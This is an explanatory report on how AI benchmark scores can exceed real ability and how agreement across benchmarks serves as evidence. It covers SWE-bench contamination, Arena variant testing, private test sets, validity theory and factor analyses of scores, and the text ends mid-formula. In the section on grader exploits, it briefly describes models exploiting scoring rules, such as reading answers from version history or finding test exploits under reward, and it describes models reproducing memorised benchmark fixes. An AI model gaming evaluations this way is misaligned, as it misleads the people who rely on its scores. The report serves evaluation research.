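# Agreement between AI benchmarks as evidence of real capability or of benchmark gaming

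## Benchmarks and the ways a score can exceed ability

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Its 500 tasks come from issues (reports of bugs or missing features) that programmers filed and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects, and a model's score is the share of them it resolves. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon routinely quoted it when they launched models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explained that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, and that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct work. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

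A high score on any benchmark may reflect ability or preparation for that particular test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A common check is whether the model does as well on other tests, especially ones it cannot have seen. How much that check can prove depends on the ways a score can exceed ability.

### What a score is taken to show

On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a copy of the project's code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix; the other checks that unrelated functions still work. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

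Strictly speaking, a benchmark score describes how a model performs in a particular set-up. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. Scores rose significantly when it upgraded its tools and raised its token limits in February 2026. Settings can affect a score as much as a generation of progress does. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to how each organization ran the test.

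Readers usually take a score for something larger. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and calls them rulers in both senses, since they measure models and also steer the field. When a company describes a model as state of the art, as Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out, it almost always means that the model came top on some benchmark. They write the score of model *i* as

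s_i = q_i + ξ_i + ε_i / B

where q_i is the model's true quality, which nobody observes directly. The term ε_i is random noise, and it matters less as B, the validity of the benchmark, goes up. The remaining term, ξ_i, is a systematic gap between score and quality. Running a test many times averages out the noise but leaves ξ where it was. If ξ were equal for all models the ranking would survive, but there is no reason to expect that, because developers prepare their models differently.

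Gaming is any practice, deliberate or not, that raises a benchmark score more than it raises the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure. In the equation, gaming adds to ξ. Training that raises score and ability together is ordinary progress, but no one can distinguish it from gaming by looking at a single score.

### How scores outrun ability

The most direct way for a score to exceed ability is test-set leakage, in which the benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter the training data. Researchers also call this contamination, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls it benchleaking. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could see each task's description and official fix, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the model it was questioning. All three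 models produced details they must have learned in training. For one task, Gemini was given only the identifier and reproduced the wording of the task and the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from inside the code that the human programmer had changed.

The faulty tests made leakage more damaging. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one case, they import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Such flaws lower the score of a model that has not seen the original fix, but a model that has memorized it can supply the right name. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for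 one of them, it recalled that a certain parameter was added in version 4.1 of Django, the web framework in question. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the record had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization may not explain all 31, since a model can also guess a likely name.

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified and their release notes are public. Many developers train on such code because it is good training material, and it includes the answers to the benchmark's problems.

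Benchmark-targeted training, or "benchmaxxing", uses material that resembles the test items but excludes the items themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested its effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned a model several times on the same training budget and varied only how much of the data came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks of interest showed limited benefit. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the result does not carry over to human votes on the live site. That objection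 is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on similar data can double a benchmark score while performance on most other tasks changes little.

Whether such training counts as gaming depends on what else improves. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles, some of which its maker, the ARC Prize organisation, publishes for training. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, after training on that public set, scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, compared with 5% for the earlier GPT-4o. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, called this a step-function increase in capability (quoted in Willison, 2024). It may well have been, but without a version of o3 that had not trained on the public puzzles, nobody could tell how much of the score came from practice. Such training is more deliberate than leakage because someone has to choose the data, but they need not have the benchmark in mind. For example,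 a company that serves its own model to the Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model, so if it trains on its customer traffic in general, it also trains on Arena prompts.

Adaptive overfitting happens when a team repeatedly changes its model, checks the benchmark score and keeps whichever version did better. After enough rounds, the surviving version fits the quirks of that test, even without any test-like training data, because the team's choices have carried information about the test into the model. The team may sincerely believe it is just improving its product. ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI agent in small grid worlds without instructions, has 25 public environments and 110 that are wholly or partly secret. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public ones as a measure of progress, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes, because developers can tune systems to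 them. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, addresses the problem by showing entrants one score during the contest and ranking them at the end on a hidden set.

A model can also exploit the grader by earning credit in a way the scoring rule fails to exclude. Each SWE-bench task comes with the project's version history, and the later part of that history contains the human fix, so a model that can run commands could read the answer there. Epoch AI therefore deletes everything after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may find such an exploit without any developer planning it. It is not always clear whether a solution is an exploit or just clever. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, requires only a final answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved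 a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed. Finding such a preprint is a real research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

Selective reporting can raise a score without any change to the model. A developer tests several versions, or one version several times, and publishes only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the scores they liked. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, just ahead of its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Because ratings are noisy, the highest of several is higher on average than any single variant's rating, even when all the variants are equally good. To show the effect of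 this noise on the live site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was only noise. This is true, but noise is also what causes the bias, because a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores will tend to publish one that is too high. The size of the bias is more open to dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and LMArena noted that such figures depend on a variance the researchers chose. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also denied that the policy was secret, since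 it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024.

New votes correct for luck but not for a variant's real fit to the tastes of Arena voters, which LMArena regards as a service to developers and Singh and colleagues regard as overfitting. For example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered was, in the site's words as Willison (2025) quotes them, "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and the Arena had to add the publicly downloadable version afterwards. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of April 2026, still allow a developer to test several unreleased variants, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release. Selective reporting always involves a person who decides which number to show, but it does not require bad faith. A company with five candidate models has to release one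 of them and will naturally choose the one that did best.

### Tests a model is unlikely to have seen

A contamination-resistant benchmark uses items that are private, newly written, dated after a model's training, or freshly generated. These four designs protect against different things.

Keeping items private blocks leakage, and it also hampers adaptive overfitting if the organisers limit how often anyone sees a score. Truong, Wang and colleagues add an argument from economics in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* In some models of incentives, a person who knows the exact scoring rule puts all their effort into what is rewarded most, while one who faces hidden or random weights has to spread the effort around. The result depends on assumptions, such as the person disliking risk, but it suggests why a developer would find it harder to prepare narrowly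 for a secret test. However, outsiders cannot check whether a secret test measures what its owner claims, and an owner who sells services to AI companies has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues would therefore keep the questions secret and publish everything about how and why the test works, much as the College Board does with the SAT. Secrecy also leaves fewer readers to catch mistakes. A June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

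The first models tested on newly written questions cannot have trained on them, so memorized answers cannot inflate their scores. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported on First Proof, a set of mathematics problems that the models had not seen before. The best model scored 6 out of 10. New questions lose this advantage once they and their answers circulate, because later models can train on them.

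When benchmark problems and their solutions are dated, outsiders can check whether a model could have seen them in training. In a comparison that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies this idea to 68 mathematical questions that were all unsolved in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have memorised a solution, because none existed. For later models, Epoch AI can drop any problem solved before the model's cutoff date and compare all models on the rest, although the list will shrink over time.

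Generated items come from a template or a program that makes a new question for each test. Recording every question doesn't defeat this design, since the same question need not appear twice. But a developer who can imitate the generator's style can produce unlimited practice material. Chatbot Arena is a human version of this design, with new prompts from new visitors every day, and the ArenaHard experiment suggests how much a model can gain from training on earlier prompts. These designs are generally good at preventing memorised answers from raising scores, but much weaker against training on similar questions. This weakness matters a great deal when someone offers a high score on a private test as proof of ability.

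### Degrees of privacy

Benchmarks described as "private" also vary in how secret they are. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions through the developer's programming interface (API) to the developer's own computers. The company can then store every question, whereas a student who sits the SAT remembers a few at most. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than tests for humans.

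ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC Prize's puzzles, has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. The semi-private tasks have gone through commercial APIs, so they carry some risk of leakage, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The fully private tasks, which decide the organisation's competitions, are in theory free of that risk. The leaderboard for frontier models nevertheless uses the semi-private tasks. Their security depends on contracts that ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to sign, in which they agree to retain no data.

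OpenAI had legitimate access to the FrontierMath problems. It paid for the benchmark and owned its core of 300 problems, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had the solutions, except those to a planned set of 50 problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

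Epoch AI later published more exact figures. FrontierMath then had 290 problems in its main tiers and 48 in Tier 4, the hardest. OpenAI had all 290 main problems and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Comparing scores on problems with and without this access tests whether it helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results show no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the sample was too small to detect a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in the main tiers, a gap would have to be nearly 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

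## Why agreement between tests counts as evidence

Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on two sets of problems, one that OpenAI had access to and one that it did not. This comparison was based on an idea that psychologists worked out in the 1950s. Researchers cannot tell from one test alone what it measures. Agreement between two tests is better evidence if the tests would go wrong for different reasons, because a fault that inflates one score will probably not inflate the other.

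### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave the idea its standard form in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They wrote about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait or ability it is claimed to measure. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method. In data from 1934 that they cite, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each pupil more than the pupil's honesty.

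Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to tabulate all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity). Measures of different traits should agree less, ideally even when they share a method (discriminant validity).

Campbell and Fiske discussed four tests that covered mechanical and electrical facts, each once with verbal items and once with pictures. The two tests of each subject agreed fairly well, correlating at 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. But tests that shared only a format agreed slightly more, at 0.63 for the verbal pair and 0.64 for the pictorial pair. Tests that shared neither subject nor format still correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist P. E. Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation came from a general factor,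 which pushed all four scores up or down together. This factor might have been real competence, picked up in a workshop, or motivation and skill at taking multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske declined to say which, writing that it "remains uninterpretable" until someone added methods and traits that differed more.

A test can also fail by correlating more strongly with a test of something else than with tests of the trait it is meant to measure. In a 1930s test of social intelligence, the part that asked people to recognise mental states correlated at 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test, but only at 0.23 and 0.31 with two other parts of the social intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske found similar results in nearly all the data they examined. Their sample may have been unusually bad, since *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010), a review of organizational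 research, attributes 18% of variance to method, less than earlier work had suggested.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies both requirements to AI. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a history or geography quiz, the results are not evidence of mathematical skill in particular, because they could equally reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

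Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this kind of check on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. One of their cases resembles the social intelligence test. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

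Benchmark comparisons fit Campbell and Fiske's method only loosely, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody designed these benchmarks as a set that tests every skill in every format, and there is no proven benchmark to compare a new one against. Two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one is faulty or because their makers meant different things by "reasoning".

### What an average removes and what it leaves

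A simple model shows how much agreement can establish. Suppose the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

s_ij = a_i + h_i + u_ij

where a is ability, h is shared preparation and u is everything specific to that benchmark, including preparation that helps only there and random noise. This divides Esposito and Zhang's systematic gap ξ in two: h follows a model from test to test, while u stays behind. Suppose also that the three parts are unrelated to one another, and that across models ability has a variance of 1, shared preparation 0.5 and the specific part 1. The numbers are only for illustration.

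The correlation between two benchmarks is their shared variance divided by the total variance of each. Suppose ability contributes a variance of 1 to both benchmarks, and factors specific to each benchmark contribute another 1. The correlation is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If shared preparation adds 0.5 to the shared variance, the correlation rises to 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. So shared preparation makes the benchmarks agree more, even though each measures ability less well.

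Averaging several benchmarks ought to help, and it does up to a point. The squared correlation between the average and ability measures how much of the variation in the average ability accounts for. For *k* benchmarks it is

R² = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/k)

The specific part shrinks as *k* grows, because a model that is lucky or well drilled on one test usually isn't on the next. The 0.5 for shared preparation stays the same.

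| Benchmarks averaged | R² without shared preparation | R² with shared preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Adding more benchmarks never raises the figure in the last column above 0.67, which two benchmarks without shared preparation already reach. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same pattern for information sources in general. Many dependent sources are worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and the limit on their precision tends to be "remarkably low".

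The scores alone do not reveal the ceiling. Given a correlation of 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula, the standard one for the reliability of an average, yields 0.94 for ten benchmarks. That figure correctly measures how well the average captures whatever the benchmarks have in common, but here they share preparation as well as ability. Kearns suggests that even if individual benchmarks have problems, many separate measurements should improve the estimate "simply by the law of large numbers". This is true of problems that differ from benchmark to benchmark but not of a problem they share, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) is right that aggregating scores does not by itself secure validity.

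If a developer drills a model for one benchmark out of ten and gains 2 points there, the average rises by only 0.2, and the drilled score stands out from the other nine. If the drilling adds 2 points on all ten, the average rises by 2 and no score stands out. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore good evidence against preparation for one particular benchmark, but almost no evidence against preparation that raises all the scores together.

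Adding a benchmark helps more if the shared preparation does not affect it. Suppose an unlimited number of ordinary benchmarks already gives an R² of 0.67. Another of the same kind adds nothing, but a single benchmark without the shared part, and just as noisy as the others, raises the R² of the best weighted combination to 0.75.

The ceiling depends on these assumptions. It rises to 0.83 if the developers with the most able models also prepare them the most, so that ability and shared preparation correlate at 0.5. It falls when the models are close in ability. If ability had a variance of only 0.25, as it might among leading models, the same amount of shared preparation would lower the ceiling to 0.33. This is a problem because people usually consult benchmarks to choose among the leading models.

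### How far a second result should shift a belief

Correlations describe a group of models, but evaluators often doubt a single model's score. Suppose a model has scored well on a public benchmark, either because it is capable or because of gaming. (For most real models, it is a bit of both.) An evaluator then gives it a new test, which a capable model would pass with probability 0.9 and one whose score came from gaming would pass with probability 0.3. By Bayes's theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so an evaluator who started at even odds should now think it 75% likely that the model is capable. A failure would be stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 and lowers the probability from 50% to 12.5%.

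Passing a second, independent test multiplies the odds by 3 again, which brings the total factor to 9 and the probability to 90%. But suppose the second test is in the same style as the first. A gamed model that passed the first has probably practiced that style, so it might pass the second with probability 0.85, against 0.95 for a capable model. The second pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, which brings the total factor to about 3.4 and the probability to 77%. Even if this ratio held for every further test in that style, it would take about ten of them to move the odds as far as one independent test.

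On one natural reading, the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that positive results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from a single one (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). Whether this is true depends on how an unreliable instrument behaves. In Hartmann and Bovens's later model, an unreliable instrument gives random results. Repeating a test on the same instrument can then provide stronger evidence than switching to another, because an instrument that keeps giving the same result is probably not random.

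Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faults in science are rarely like this. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same number, whether or not it means anything. In Claveau's version, an unreliable source has a fixed bias. If two sources share that bias completely, the second positive report adds no evidence, whereas a report from a source with independent reliability always adds some. Benchmark gaming seems much closer to this version. A model that has practised a format will do well at it again, so repeating the test cannot show why it did well.

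Most pairs of tests are partly independent. Claveau gives the example of OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory but had its own detector. Its measurement could expose a defect in OPERA's detector, which became the official explanation for the result, but not a fault in the beam. Similarly, a new version of a benchmark with different items in the same format can expose memorised answers, but not the effect of practice with the format.

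Variety does not always help, though. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish sources that have different reasons to be unreliable from sources that test different aspects of a hypothesis. When they compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, all else equal, different reasons for unreliability always made the evidence stronger, but testing different aspects sometimes made it weaker. If two tests may share a bias, and each looks for something that even a true hypothesis often fails to produce, then bias can explain two successes more easily than the truth of the hypothesis can. A model can therefore deserve more suspicion if it passes everything, including tasks that capable models usually fail. OpenAI reasoned similarly about the nearly impossible SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

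Osimani and Landes describe another exception in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. Repeating a possibly biased set-up can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than changing the set-up, if the biased version still separates true hypotheses from false ones better than the unbiased version. A test that every model has practised for could meet this condition if the practice evened out differences unrelated to ability. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best "an exception-prone rule of thumb". It works fairly well for benchmarks, since the usual worry is that the same preparation raised scores on both tests.

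### What makes two benchmarks independent

Two benchmarks are independent if whatever makes one score misleading does not also make the other misleading. Their scores can still be related, since able models should do well on both if both measure coding. Claveau and Grenier offer a practical way to judge independence that carries over easily to benchmarks. The test is whether learning that a model's score on the first benchmark was inflated would make one more suspicious of its score on the second.

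Campbell and Fiske called independence "a matter of degree" and advised researchers who couldn't achieve it completely to vary the materials, the setting, the observers and the scoring. With AI benchmarks, the obvious thing to vary first is the source of the items, because a model that has memorised the code of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified would have an advantage on any other benchmark that drew on the same projects.

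Desai and colleagues took benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) and examined what predicted whether two of them would rank models alike. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that ask for a written answer. Among bias benchmarks, the race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed more closely with each other than different benchmarks of the same kind of bias did.

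The grader can matter even more. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into those graded by a language model and all the others, the effect of a shared concept vanished and the coefficient for a shared type of grader was 0.526. The benchmarks weren't designed to isolate the grader, so some of this effect may come from open-ended questions in general. But a plausible mechanism is that judge models give higher scores to a certain style of answer, so a developer who trains for that style gains on every benchmark that uses such a judge. Human graders have a similar problem. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, ratings of how popular people were and how much they liked others correlated at 0.84 when the same observers rated both together, but at 0.47 when the two measures came from separate tasks.

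Choosing which skill the second test should measure is harder, because a more distant skill is not always better. Training aimed at a coding benchmark is unlikely to help on a history quiz, so the quiz is independent of that training, but it reveals little about coding. In the score model, if two benchmarks measure abilities that correlate at 0.5, the scores will correlate at only 0.25 even without gaming. Doing well on both tests is more impressive when the skills are less related, but a model's failure to do so is also harder to interpret. The best second test for checking a suspicious score measures the same skill and differs from the first in as many other ways as possible.

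The value of agreement as evidence also depends on whether the developer tuned on the tests. If a developer picks among versions of a model by their average score on a fixed set of public tests, the selection can inflate scores on all of them, however different the tests look. A test outside the set avoids this problem unless the developer prepared for something very like it, as OpenAI did when it trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

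## How far benchmark scores agree, and what the common factor may be

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test different skills. Researchers who analyse tables of scores keep finding a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation between models. They agree much less about what this factor represents. This matters for detecting gaming because the factor reflects shared preparation as well as ability.

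### From a table of scores to a factor

The five models below are invented. A and B are old and weak, while C, D and E are recent and close to one another. Each cell shows the model's score, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (5th) | 10 (5th) | 30 (5th) |
| B | 31 (4th) | 28 (4th) | 42 (4th) |
| C | 70 (3rd) | 66 (1st) | 75 (2nd) |
| D | 74 (2nd) | 58 (3rd) | 80 (1st) |
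| E | 79 (1st) | 61 (2nd) | 71 (3rd) |

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks, then for *n* models

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Between mathematics and coding, model C's rank changes by two places and D's and E's by one each, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The other two pairs of benchmarks also have a correlation of 0.7. All of this agreement depends on the two old models, since the correlation among C, D and E alone is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

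The first component in a principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If every pair of *k* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the total variance. For the ranks in the table, that is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 80%. Three unrelated benchmarks would still give 33%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

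Factor analysis separates what each benchmark shares with the others from what is unique to it, and builds factors only from the shared part. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. In the example, every loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, because the product of two benchmarks' loadings must equal the correlation between them, 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the variance. PCA gives a higher figure because, as Kearns points out, it in effect assumes that benchmarks have no errors of their own.

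Either method can keep extracting dimensions, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. A common check is parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on random tables of the same size and keeps only the dimensions larger than chance would produce.

### Agreement in real scores

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks (its methods note says 15) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs within the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is strong convergent validity but weak discriminant validity, because a coding benchmark predicts model rankings in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does. The correlations for individual pairs are rough, since some pairs may share as few as five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models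 have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first study to apply factor analysis to language models, found three factors rather than one. Across 29 models, scores on the 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), so a developer's choices could raise a model's score on one factor while lowering it on another. The researchers acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor because they had so few models.

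Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people, whose scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor accounting for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest the figures are higher because models perform more consistently than people and because many of the tests were very long, which reduces noise. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63.

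The choice of tests probably contributed too. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, so they shared a source and a format. The correlations also did not follow the skills that the tests were supposed to measure. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, as a reasoning test. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with their two other reasoning tests but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test. Their planned model, which had four separate abilities under a general one, failed. A single factor did not fit well either, and they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

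Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They take this as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

Other researchers find many factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They used a broader set of tasks than Haznitrama and colleagues and a more generous stopping rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than one average benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shows that this rule can be too lenient. In a table of nine models and six benchmarks, the second component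 had the variance of 1.49 benchmarks, so the rule would have kept it. Parallel analysis rejected it because 5% of random tables of that size gave 1.92 or more. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number, and a large first factor can coexist with several small ones.

### What the mix of models adds

In the invented table, including two old models turned a negative correlation into a strong positive one. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

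To estimate the size of this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model stood above or below the line. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, this reduced the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that scores well for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others.

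Kearns similarly tested the effect of size, using 4,395 openly available models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The average rank correlation across 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, was 0.64. It dropped to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Both results suggest that a wide spread of models accounts for a fair part of the agreement, but less than half.

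Kearns's standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Because this factor rose with model size, he calls it an illusory stand-in for scale. His own model, which takes size into account and assumes an S-shaped relation between capability and score, produced two large factors instead (41% and 36%). However, a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the dominant factor seems to have broken up because of the curve rather than the allowance for size. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Even a factor that tracks size could be an ability, if larger models are more able because they are larger.

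The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. He divided the models by release date and found that the first component's share dropped from 92% for March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% for April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising after they had all scaled up the same recipe. But each of these periods had only seven models with complete scores. A share of 77% over five benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.7, and with seven models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.95. In the latest period, the share was 64%, based on four models and four benchmarks. A second factor seems to appear there, but Krakauer treats it as unconfirmed.

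Missing data is the main reason for these small numbers. Krakauer looked for scores from 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores existed. Developers had stopped reporting scores on the older benchmarks by the time the newer ones came out, so few models have a full set.

He also reports that once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from the calculation itself. Because the first component weights the five benchmarks about equally, what remains of each model's five scores after removing it must sum to nearly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated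 with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short coding tasks (0.53).

### One number from dozens of benchmarks

If one dimension accounts for most of the variation, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed attempt at such a number. Epoch AI now calculates it from 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models.

An ordinary average would not work, because no model has taken all the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and sets the expected score at

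1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

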